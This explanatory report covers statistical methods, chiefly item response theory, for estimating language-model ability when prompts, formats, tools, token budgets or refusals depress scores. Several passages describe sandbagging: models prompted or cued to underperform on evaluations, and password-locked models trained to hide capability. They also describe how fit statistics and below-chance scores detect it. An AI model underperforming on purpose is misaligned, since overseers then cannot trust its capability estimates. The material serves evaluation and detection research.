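# Estimating a language model's ability when test items under-elicit its performance

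## What under-elicitation is and how item response models estimate ability

Evaluators measure a language model's ability by testing it on items, which are questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answer. An item under-elicits when the model fails it more often than its ability warrants. This can result from the wording of the prompt, the required answer format, a refusal, or a deliberate effort to do badly. Psychometrics, the field that developed the statistics of human testing, has long-standing methods for inferring an unobserved ability from a set of answers. Those methods attribute a wrong answer to limited ability plus some random error, which poorly describes a model that could have answered correctly under a different prompt.

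*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) shows the effect on a single test item. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six prompts. With the bare question, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials. Giving it an expert role had no effect by itself, but when the prompt also made it write out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 of 20. A fuller prompt that included facts about the user raised this to 20 of 20. The four-step instruction contains no information about cars, so the model already had what it needed to answer correctly when it was given the bare question. Because the experiment covers only one question and one model, it is weak evidence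 of how common such gaps are.

### Why models fail items they could solve

Prompts can also lower a model's score. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), accuracy with the same four-step framework fell to between 0% and 30% inside a long prompt of the kind a commercial product uses. Scoring can also fail, as it did when Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive". It could not classify answers that discussed both, and returned 0% for every condition, including those that later scored 85% or more.

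Answer format is a related cause, but studies disagree on whether accuracy falls mainly because the prompt requests a format or because software enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models maths, science and logic problems, with and without a requirement to answer in a structured format such as JSON or LaTeX. All six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy on average. Qwen3-8B started at 62.5% and lost 6.6 points when the prompt requested the format, and 8.7 when software also enforced the format's grammar. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing on average from the request alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON barely lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while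 enforcing its grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different problems and mostly different models, which may explain the disagreement. It is therefore safer for evaluators to measure the loss on the model they are testing.

Sometimes a model reasons correctly but formats its answer wrongly. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two models that occasionally misformatted their multiple-choice answers, so the evaluators used another language model to extract the answers before scoring. A forum post, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, lists misformatted answers, models that give up early, and evaluators who withhold crucial tools among the reasons models score too low in developers' own evaluations.

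Language models score higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, when they can use tools. In figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' documents, GPT-5.5 scored 41.4% without tools and 52.2% with them, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and 57.9%, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% and 64.5%. The gain differs between models, so testing without tools lowers their scores and also changes the gaps between them.

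Short reasoning has the same uneven effect. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to twelve models on seven benchmarks with budgets of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). For Humanity's Last Exam they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a publicly reported limit of 64,000. Larger budgets raised scores substantially on that test and on benchmarks in mathematics, terminal use and cybersecurity. Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can understate their ability more than that of older models. The gains did not come only from longer reasoning, because the models could also submit repeatedly, and in one of the two conditions they were told after each submission whether it was correct. Many real users could not give that feedback.

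Refusals can remove a large part of a test. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model refused 222 of them. It scored 79.7% when refusals were counted as wrong, below the three comparison models, and 96.6% on the questions it answered. All three other models got 215 of its 258 misses right, so difficulty probably doesn't explain most of them. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, leaving seven answers, which are too few to estimate its ability.

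The last cause is sandbagging, in which the model or its developer deliberately lowers the model's performance on an evaluation. Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or pressured to underperform. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) first measured models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, and then prompted them to hit specified accuracies; several closed models underperformed markedly. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can also underperform without an explicit target when the prompt contains cues about the consequences of a high score, even if they have had no training in deception.

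*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is judged against a capability that may be unknown, a problem throughout this subject that makes sandbagged answers hard to count. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines sandbagging as the suppression of "demonstrated capability", which assumes that someone has seen the capability demonstrated. The experiments in *Propensities Please* count an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, reading the full transcript with the reasoning, judges the error deliberate. This method works to the extent that the reasoning reveals the intention.

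### Ability under a stated condition

If a model's success rate on one item can move from 0% to 100% with the prompt, "the model's ability" is not a well-defined quantity until someone states the prompt. The same goes for the answer format, the tools, the token budget, the sampling settings and any further training. Together these make up the elicitation condition. Ability, written θ, is then the quantity that a statistical model infers from a test-taker's answers, for a stated domain of tasks and a stated elicitation condition. The elicitation loss is the difference in ability between the best condition the evaluator has specified and the condition of the test:

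δ = θ(best stated condition) − θ(tested condition)

Published work often omits the elicitation condition. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a capability claim without this condition is really a claim about a test configuration. In their audit of academic papers on language models, only 21.2% of the full texts dealing with reasoning models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

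Stating the condition doesn't settle which condition matters, and refusals force a choice. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) explains that an evaluator who gives refusals a score of zero measures how the deployed model behaves, whereas one who leaves them out measures how well it does when it agrees to attempt the task. The two methods estimate different things, so neither is an error. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked highest on the questions it answered itself and dropped significantly where testers scored refusals as failures.

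Excluding refusals can bias the estimate, because the refused items may differ from the rest. On MedQA, 92.3% of Fable 5's refusals were on preclinical, basic-science questions, which made up only 45.1% of the questions it answered. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, found no significant difference in difficulty between the tasks Fable 5 answered and those it refused, but rightly warns that this does not make the answered tasks a fair sample. Fable 5's accuracy on MedQA would be 79.7% if it had failed all 222 refused questions and 97.2% if it had solved them all. Any estimate between those figures depends on an assumption about how it would have done on the refused questions.

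An evaluator concerned with dangerous capabilities has roughly three targets to choose from.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on representative inputs, and possesses it if it performs well under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate a French word as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this standard, the four-step car wash prompt is a fair test of what the model possesses.

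One possible target for the estimate is the performance that fine-tuning could elicit. Anyone who holds the model's weights can train it further, and a modest amount of training often removes refusals, so this is the natural target when the weights are public or might leak. Its particular risk is over-elicitation, where the model learns the skill from training that was only supposed to reveal it.

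The third target is what the model could do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a misaligned system acting autonomously might use capabilities that human evaluators had failed to find. This target is the hardest to estimate because an evaluator can write reasonable prompts and fine-tune the model, but cannot ensure that it uses its full ability. Answers from the other two conditions are therefore only indirect evidence of what the model could do on its own.

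### A theory of capability, and the problem of upper bounds

Researchers usually publish benchmark scores without stating any of these choices. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) observes that they often report scores as if they were capabilities. It proposes borrowing the idea of construct validity from psychology, which is the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

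Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position* (a different Jo from the author of the car wash study), make the demand more exact. They argue that a score supports a conclusion about capability only through a theory of how capability produces answers, and that evaluators should state the theory. Most evaluations, on their account, use classical test theory without saying so. That theory writes an observed score φ as a true score plus an error,

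φ = θ + ε,

where the error averages zero and does not depend on θ. Under these assumptions, taking the average over items is a sensible thing to do. Language models violate them, because their performance shifts systematically with the phrasing x of an item, the settings h and the context c. Jo and Wilson therefore write the score on item i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Making the test longer does not necessarily average out the extra terms. Jo and Wilson assume that the shift s averages zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question, so that averaging over many rewordings recovers the capability. This seems a reasonable start for ordinary sensitivity to wording. Under-elicitation is harder to handle because a refusal or a missing tool mostly pushes scores down, and averaging over twenty prompts that all trigger the refusal only gives a precise estimate of the lowered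 score.

Because of this asymmetry, Barnett and Thiergart argue, evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the evaluator elicited it badly. There is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was as good as it could be, so even many failures do not show that the capability is absent. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a 2024 security benchmark, and the same model reached 71% on a single attempt with new scaffolding (the software around the model that supplies tools and organises its work). Greenblatt and colleagues reach a similar point from their definition, since a hard-to-find prompt that would elicit the capability might always exist. Two years on, McFadyen and colleagues still describe their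 own multi-million-token results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit.

The argument seems right, but its strength depends on whether the concern is misuse or a system acting on its own. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle bound the risk if they are better than attackers at drawing out capabilities. They think current evaluations fall well short of this. For a system acting on its own, there are no attackers to compare evaluators with. The argument also applies to statistical estimates. An estimate's upper confidence limit covers ability only in the tested condition, and extending it to a condition that elicits better performance requires a further assumption about the size of δ.

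### The logistic models

Item response models replace the average score with a theory of how ability and item properties combine. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the standard two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves item i is

Pᵢ = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the probability of success is 50%. The discrimination a is a positive number that determines how steeply this probability rises with ability around that point. The one-parameter model gives every item the same discrimination, usually 1, so items differ only in difficulty.

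The scale is easier to understand in terms of odds. A success probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of those odds, called the logit, is 1.10. The item response model can be rearranged so that the logit of success equals a(θ − b). With a = 1, a language model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a logit of 1, which means odds of 2.72 to 1 and a success probability of 0.73. The table shows the same calculation for a language model with θ = 1.

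| Difficulty b | P with a = 1 | P with a = 2 | P with a = 1, after an elicitation loss of 1 logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The last column replaces θ with θ − δ. A loss of one logit lowers the success probability by 23 percentage points on the item at difficulty 0 but by only 7 on the easiest item, which is why percentage-point drops on different tests are hard to compare. A rough conversion of the overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam gives a loss from going without tools of 0.44 logits for GPT-5.5 and 0.23 for Mythos 5. A model with θ = 1 and a loss of 1 has exactly the same success probabilities as a model with θ = 0 and no loss, so a loss that is uniform across items is undetectable from the answers.

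Estimation runs the formula backwards. The evaluator knows the a and b of each item from earlier calibration, observes answers yᵢ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and looks for the θ that makes those answers most probable. This is the value that maximises the log-likelihood,

ℓ(θ) = Σ [yᵢ log Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − Pᵢ)].

Setting the slope of ℓ to zero gives the condition Σ aᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ) = 0. In the one-parameter model this means choosing θ so that the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number.

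If a model solves three of five items with a = 1 and difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, its estimated ability is θ = 0.59, where the five probabilities of success add up to 3. They add up to 2.92 at θ = 0.5 and 3.01 at θ = 0.6. The estimate is the same whichever three items the model solves.

When items have unequal discriminations, the estimate depends on which items a model solves as well as how many. If the middle item has a = 2 and the others are unchanged, a model that solves the three easiest items gets an estimate of 0.68. A model that fails the middle item but solves the item at difficulty 1 also has three correct answers, but its estimate is 0.00 because the middle item counts double. Jo and Wilson warn that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates, and that readers who do not know the theory behind the number will misread it. Because items with higher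 discrimination count more, an under-eliciting item also distorts the estimate more if its discrimination is high.

The precision of the estimate depends on the Fisher information, I(θ) = Σ aᵢ²Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), which is largest when the items discriminate strongly (large aᵢ) and the model has a nearly even chance of answering them correctly. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error, is approximately 1/√I(θ). For the five items with a = 1 it is 1.10 logits, so three correct answers out of five give a very imprecise estimate of ability. A test with twenty items at each of the five difficulties reduces the standard error to 0.25.

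A small standard error does not rule out under-elicitation. Suppose a model can solve 60 of those 100 items, which would give an estimate of 0.59, but it refuses 20 of those 60 and the evaluator scores the refusals as wrong. The score drops to 40 and the estimate to −0.59. The standard error is still 0.25, so the 95% interval runs from −1.07 to −0.11, well below the 0.59 the model would have received without the refusals. Adding more items of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centered near −0.59.

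### Models with a known answer

The right value is known in advance in this invented example, but it usually isn't with a real model, so an evaluator who corrects an estimate upwards can't check the correction. Password-locked models make such a check possible. Greenblatt and colleagues introduced them in 2024 because so few natural elicitation failures were known that they were hard to study systematically. They train a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker model's answers when it doesn't. In their coding experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters behaved like one with 1 billion when the prompt had no password.

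The evaluator can then test the same model twice, without the password and with it. The answers without the password serve as the under-elicited test, and the answers with it show what the model can do. A method given only the first set should produce an ability estimate close to the one from the second set, and the difference between the two is its error. Greenblatt and colleagues used this set-up to evaluate fine-tuning. A few good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while MMLU required a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, performance stayed lower however many the model was trained on.

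Password-locked models are a demanding test for any method that works from answers because they imitate a weaker model. A refusal is visible, but a locked model attempts the problem and gets it wrong, much as a model of low ability would. The model's true ability is known only for the performance the researchers trained into it, on one kind of task under one password. A capability hidden by a developer or by the model itself could look quite different.

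## Which losses the answers alone can reveal

An evaluator can compare a password-locked model's answers with and without the password. For an ordinary model, the evaluator usually has answers only from the tested condition, and has to judge from them whether the model lost performance and how much. How well the evaluator can do this depends on which items and which models the loss affects.

### Four patterns of loss

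| Where the loss falls | Result in the item response model | Rankings of models | Absolute claims about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, one model | Lower ability for that model | Distorted: the model ranks too low | Distorted: its ability looks too low |
| Some items, all models equally | Higher difficulty for those items | Not distorted | Distorted: models seem unable to do tasks they can do |
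| Some items, a group of models | Differential item functioning (DIF): the items are harder for the group at equal ability | Distorted between the group and other models | Distorted for the group |
| Some items, one model | Misfit: a pattern of answers that is improbable at the model's estimated ability | Distorted for that model | Distorted for that model |

If one model loses the same amount on every item, its answers alone can't reveal the loss. A loss that all models share on some items is equally hard to detect. For example, if a scoring program rejects a common way of writing the correct answer to some items, calibration gives those items a higher difficulty, and nothing in the data shows that they should be easier. The models keep their order as long as they all lose the same amount, but their losses can easily differ. A small token budget, for instance, probably lowers newer models'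 scores more than older models' scores.

Differential item functioning (DIF) arises when the loss differs between groups of models. In the format experiments by Lee and colleagues, the loss differed between open-weight models and most commercial models. If a test mixed structured and free-text items, the structured items would therefore be harder for the open-weight models than for commercial models of the same ability.

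When the loss affects some items for a single model, that model fails items that others with its score usually solve. Claude Fable 5's refusals on MedQA, which fell mostly on preclinical questions, are an example. An evaluator can't estimate a separate loss for each model on each item, because with one answer per pair those estimates could fit any data perfectly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an approach with fewer parameters, which extends the one-parameter model by giving every language model and every item a position in a shared space. The distance between the two enters the logit of success. Large distances point to items on which a language model does worse than its overall performance predicts, but they don't explain the cause, since a model that knows little chemistry and one that refuses chemistry questions could end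 up at the same distance from the chemistry items.

### Why the answers identify only differences in loss

An ability scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to every model's ability and to every item's difficulty leaves the success probabilities unchanged, so analysts set the zero by convention, for example by making the average difficulty 0. This scale indeterminacy is harmless while all models answer under the same conditions, but it becomes a serious problem once a loss affects only one group of models.

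Let i label the models and j the items, and let Gᵢ be 1 for models in the affected group and 0 for the others. If γⱼ is the group's loss on item j, the one-parameter model becomes

logit Pᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ − γⱼGᵢ.

Now add a constant c to the loss on every item, and add the same c to the ability of every model in the affected group. For those models the logit is

(θᵢ + c) − bⱼ − (γⱼ + c) = θᵢ − bⱼ − γⱼ,

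which is what it was before. For the other models nothing has changed at all. Every possible set of answers is therefore exactly as probable under the new values as under the old ones, whatever c is, and collecting more answers does not help.

For example, suppose the affected group has an average ability of 1 and loses 0, 0 and 2 logits on three items. An average ability of 2 with losses of 1, 1 and 3 fits the answers equally well. So does an average ability of −1 with losses of −2, −2 and 0, where a negative loss means that the group finds an item easier than it should. In all three versions, the group loses 2 logits more on the third item than on each of the other two. The answers identify only the differences between losses, such as γ₃ − γ₁.

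Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, derive this result for groups of human test-takers and warn against reading too much into the differences. When two items differ in loss, the answers do not show which is at fault, and items that show no difference may still both be affected by the same amount.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, cite a theorem that this shift is the only indeterminacy in the model when there are at least three items and both groups are very large. In their version of the model, items can differ in discrimination, but each item has the same discrimination in both groups. If an elicitation problem also changes how sharply items discriminate, both the zero and the unit of the group's scale are undetermined, and the analyst needs a second assumption to fix the unit.

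### The same limit in a single test

Humphry and Montuoro (2021) report a related result for a single test scored with the one-parameter (Rasch) model in *The Rasch Model Cannot Reveal Systematic Differential Item Functioning in Single Tests*. When the whole test puts a group at a disadvantage, the group's lower scores produce lower ability estimates, and at those estimates its expected total equals its observed total. The group can therefore do worse than expected on some items only if it does better than expected on others.

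Humphry and Montuoro illustrate this with 1,604 Australian school students who took a test of verbal and non-verbal reasoning. When the researchers analysed the non-verbal part alone, boys were 0.26 logits ahead on average, but the test showed no sign of bias, with 16 items favouring boys and 17 favouring girls. When they estimated each student's ability from both parts together, 22 non-verbal items favoured boys and 12 favoured girls, while 23 verbal items favoured girls and 6 favoured boys.

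If a structured answer format may be lowering a language model's score, an evaluator can similarly add free-text items on the same subject and compare the model's results on the two sets of items. This again measures a difference between the sets. Humphry and Montuoro also caution that adding items changes the definition of the trait, so the new items have to belong to the domain that the evaluator wants to measure.

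Experiments on language models show the same limit. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and then tested them on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. To detect the instruction, they used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of answers is at its estimated ability, with a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models. The statistic flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, 97% when a trigger phrase activated the instruction for particular items, and 35% when the instruction applied to every item.

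That 35% is well above the false-alarm rate, perhaps because the instruction did not shift all items by the same amount. The extra caution raised the models' scores, the reverse of under-elicitation, because HarmBench counts a refusal as a success. The algebra is the same whether scores rise or fall, but a model that hides a skill may produce a different pattern of answers from one that refuses more.

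### Scores below chance

Multiple-choice items may offer a way around the limit. *Below-Chance Blindness* borrows the idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use forced-choice tests to detect patients who feign memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers should score at chance, so someone who scores well below chance must be recognising correct answers in order to avoid them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 correct answers on average, and a guesser would score 10 or fewer less than once in a thousand tests. This works on a single test-taker because the chance level is known in advance rather than estimated from the answers.

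However, a model can underperform without avoiding the correct answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small models prompted to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead. A password-locked model that imitates a weaker model would probably not score below chance either. A model can also score below chance without hiding its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got Jo's bare car wash question right, although guessing between walking and driving would have been right half the time. It was probably misled by the short distance and had no reason to hide the answer. A score far below chance is therefore a reason to investigate, but a score at or above chance is only weak evidence against hidden ability.

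### Anchor items and loss-free conditions

In all other cases, we need an assumption that fixes c to turn differences in loss into actual losses. The traditional assumption is that certain items, called anchor items, are free of DIF. One anchor is enough in principle, because if γⱼ is known to be 0 for one item, no shift is possible and we can calculate all the other losses from the differences.

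If the anchor is itself affected, its full error carries over to every other estimate. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items, of which three work equally well for both groups and two are easier for one group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly uses the last item as the anchor will conclude that the three sound items are 0.8 logits too hard for that group, and will overestimate the group's average ability by the same amount. Under-elicitation causes the opposite error. If the anchor loses 1 logit, the group's estimated ability is 1 logit too low. Using several anchors is a partial check, because they give conflicting estimates only if their losses differ.

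The reason for trusting an anchor therefore has to come from outside the answers. Some causes of loss can be ruled out from the item's format, since a JSON requirement can't lower performance on a free-text item and missing tools can't lower it on an item that needs none. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to rule out, because a model can fail any item on purpose. If it sandbags only on dangerous subjects, harmless items would be free of that loss, but they may measure a different ability.

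This choice matters in research on translated benchmarks. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested about 100 language models on a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and a general knowledge benchmark in 7. To compare each language with English, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. This let them test whether a particular item became unusually hard in translation, after allowing for some languages being harder overall. Stable rankings are a sensible basis for this test, but they are evidence only of relative difficulty. If Swahili prompts lowered performance by 1 logit on every item, the rankings would stay the same and the whole loss would look like lower ability in Swahili.

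*The Masked Advantage* (2026) makes the stronger assumption that a question is equally difficult in every language. It estimates a separate ability for each model in each language, so it attributes the entire effect of language to ability. This is reasonable for measuring how well a model performs when people use it in Swahili, but it can't show how much of a low score comes from missing knowledge and how much from poor elicitation.

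An evaluator who can test the same model again has a better option, which is to compare its results with those from a condition known to be free of loss. The model's underlying ability, θ, is the same in both conditions, so the drop on each item directly measures the loss on that item. By this method, Qwen3-8B lost roughly 0.27 logits when the prompt requested a structured format and its score fell from 62.5% to 55.9%. This is the loss relative to free-text answers, so it excludes any loss in free text itself, for example from having too few tokens. For most causes of under-elicitation, assuming that the comparison condition is free of loss seems the safest of the available assumptions, because an evaluator can improve that condition and see whether scores rise further. The assumption fails if the model sandbags in both conditions.

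### When most items are affected

Without trustworthy anchors or a second condition, analysts usually assume that only a minority of items have DIF. One way to apply this assumption is to choose the c that minimizes the sum of the absolute losses. With equal discriminations, this sets the median loss to zero. In Wallin and Huang's five-item example, the median is 0, so the rule gives the correct answer even if the analyst doesn't know which items are sound.

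Chen and colleagues work out when the rule succeeds. If all items have equal discrimination, it always succeeds when more than half of them are free of DIF. It can succeed with fewer DIF-free items if some of the others favour one group and some the other, because the two kinds balance around the median. Under-elicitation mostly lowers performance, so the effects will usually not balance in this way. When they all go in one direction, the rule fails once half or more of the items are affected.

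The guarantee is more demanding when discriminations are unequal. If the most discriminating item has ρ times the discrimination of the least, slightly more than ρ/(1 + ρ) of the items must be sound. This threshold is two-thirds for ρ = 2. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of their eight safety benchmarks, which would raise the threshold to 91%. The rule may still work when fewer items are sound, but it is not guaranteed to.

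The rule fails in the following example. A test has 20 items, all with difficulty 0 and equal discrimination. A group of models has ability 1 and loses 2 logits on 12 of the items, perhaps because those items require a format the models handle badly. It loses nothing on the other 8. The median loss is 2, so the rule subtracts 2 from every loss and from the group's ability.

| | True values | Values the rule selects |
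|---|---|---|
| Ability of the group | 1 | −1 |
| Loss on the 12 affected items | 2 | 0 |
| Loss on the 8 sound items | 0 | −2 |
| Success probability on the affected items | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Success probability on the sound items | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Number of items with DIF | 12 | 8 |
| Sum of absolute losses | 24 | 16 |

Both columns predict the same answers. The second has fewer items with DIF and less DIF in total, so any method that assumes few affected items will select it. Such a method flags the 8 sound items as too easy for the group and treats the 12 affected ones as normal.

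Correcting with the median rule gives a worse estimate than making no correction. The group answers 9.1 of the 20 items correctly on average, and an evaluator who ignored DIF would estimate its ability at −0.19. The median rule lowers this estimate to −1, but the true value is 1. Requiring the losses to average zero, another common choice, gives −0.2. Wallin and Huang note that the answers alone justify neither rule. If only 8 items were affected, the median rule would return the correct ability. If 10 were affected, every value between −1 and 1 would satisfy the rule equally well.

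Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021), in *Anchor Point Selection*, found the same failure in simulations. When 60% of the items favoured one group by the same amount, most of the methods they compared took those items as the sound ones, so false alarms rose sharply and detection of the items with DIF collapsed. Most methods could still separate the two sets of items but couldn't tell which set was sound. When the researchers counted a result as correct whichever set it labelled as sound, most methods performed about as well as they had with fewer affected items.

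Strobl and colleagues consider both solutions equally valid and recommend inspecting every plausible alignment of the two groups as well as the best-scoring one. For an evaluator of language models, the two are rarely equally plausible. An awkward format could easily make 12 items too hard for certain models. The other 8 would be too easy mainly if the models had seen them in training, and the evaluator can look for evidence of that. If nothing makes items easier than they should be, then no loss can be negative, and the smallest loss that fits the answers is 0 on the 8 sound items, which gives the correct ability of 1. With real data, this estimate would depend heavily on random error in whichever items looked easiest, and it would miss any loss common to all 20. At best it gives a lower bound on ability.

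### Evidence from outside the test

An earlier ability estimate for the same model can also determine the constant. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability from 40 items and flagged a run if the new estimate differed from the previous one by more than the smallest difference 40 items can resolve. This caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction to be cautious covered every item, while person-fit had caught 35%. Most of the shifts were large, with a median of 1.69 logits.

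The comparison assumes that the earlier estimate was free of loss. A model that underperformed both times would show no shift, and a newly released model has no earlier estimate. Its predecessor's estimate is a poor substitute, because a real difference in ability between the two versions would look the same as a difference in elicitation. The provider may also have changed the model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the same test to detect such substitutions, so a shift in estimated ability does not by itself point to sandbagging.

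For a new model, an evaluator might instead predict ability from its scale, such as its parameter count, and treat a large shortfall as a sign of loss. Kearns tested how well size predicts scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard and found that it explained between 12% and 52% of the variation. Kearns also fitted statistical models to the lowest 80% of scores on each task and used them to predict the top 20%. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56 on a logit scale, compared with 1.16 for predictions from capabilities estimated on the other tasks. One task with an extreme error inflates the average for size, but the typical error on the median task was still about 1.3 logits.

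A loss of 1 logit would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between models of the same size. Better data on size would not remove the prediction's other problem, which is bias. The prediction describes how models of that size usually score on a leaderboard, and many of those models may be under-elicited too. A model that matches the prediction could still have lost as much as the others.

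## Calibrating test items on a small number of models

The calculations so far took each item's difficulty and discrimination as known. An evaluator has to estimate both from other models' answers, and any error in these estimates carries over to the ability estimate of the model under test.

### Many items, few test-takers

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, whereas benchmarks have many items and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated 5,067 items on at most 192 models. In an extreme case, *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated 41,871 items on 12 models.

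Having few models mainly reduces the accuracy of the item estimates. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found in simulations that the error in item parameters shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of models, while the error in abilities shrinks as 1/√J, where J is the number of items. A longer test therefore does little to improve the estimates for each item. Querying the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the noise in that model's answers without adding a test-taker.

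In the one-parameter model, the standard error of an item's difficulty is about 1/√ΣP(1 − P), where the sum is over the calibrating models. The table assumes these models' abilities are known and follow a standard normal distribution, so real errors will usually be larger.

| Calibrating models | Standard error, item of difficulty 0 | Standard error, item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
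| 30 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Requesting a structured format lowered Qwen3-8B's performance by about 0.27 logits. With 30 calibrating models, a drop of that size on a single item would be indistinguishable from calibration error.

Many of the models are also related. Of the 192, 36 are Alibaba's Qwen models, and the list includes different snapshots of the same model. Takayama and Shimizu found that models with similar average scores on one MMLU subject fell into separate bands of estimated ability, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. If models come in families of size m, and answers within a family correlate at ρ after controlling for ability, N models provide roughly as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of six and a correlation of 0.3, 192 models would be equivalent to about 77 independent ones.

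### Why discrimination estimates diverge

Discrimination is harder to estimate than difficulty, and sometimes the answers give no finite estimate. Suppose four models have abilities −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the two stronger ones solve an item that the two weaker ones fail. If the difficulty is 0, the probability of these answers is 0.26 when the discrimination a is 1, 0.48 when a = 2, 0.85 when a = 5 and 0.99 when a = 10. The probability keeps rising towards 1 as a grows, so no finite value of a maximises it, and the software reports whatever large value it had reached when it stopped.

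A perfect split can easily happen by chance. An item with a true discrimination of 1 would split these four models perfectly about a quarter of the time. If the two middle models had swapped answers, the estimate would have been 0.91. Perfect splits become rarer as the cohort grows, but a benchmark with thousands of items has many chances to produce one.

An item's estimated difficulty diverges in the same way when every model solves it or every model fails it. Analysts often drop such items because they don't distinguish between models. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 public runs on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found 27 that no run solved. Some unsolved items may be extremely hard, while others may have a faulty scoring program or require a tool that no model had, so they are worth inspecting for under-elicitation before they are dropped.

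### Priors and split-half checks

Analysts usually keep estimates from diverging by using a prior, which makes extreme parameter values less probable before they look at the answers. The prior subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood. If the prior for ln a is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is 2(ln a)², and the estimate for the perfectly split item becomes 1.26 instead of infinity.

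Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a prior of this type on discrimination and a normal prior on the item's intercept (the logit of success at θ = 0). To test the effect, they randomly split their models into two halves and calibrated the items separately on each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of it remained in the second. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, 68% and 76% remained, and most of the estimates hardly changed.

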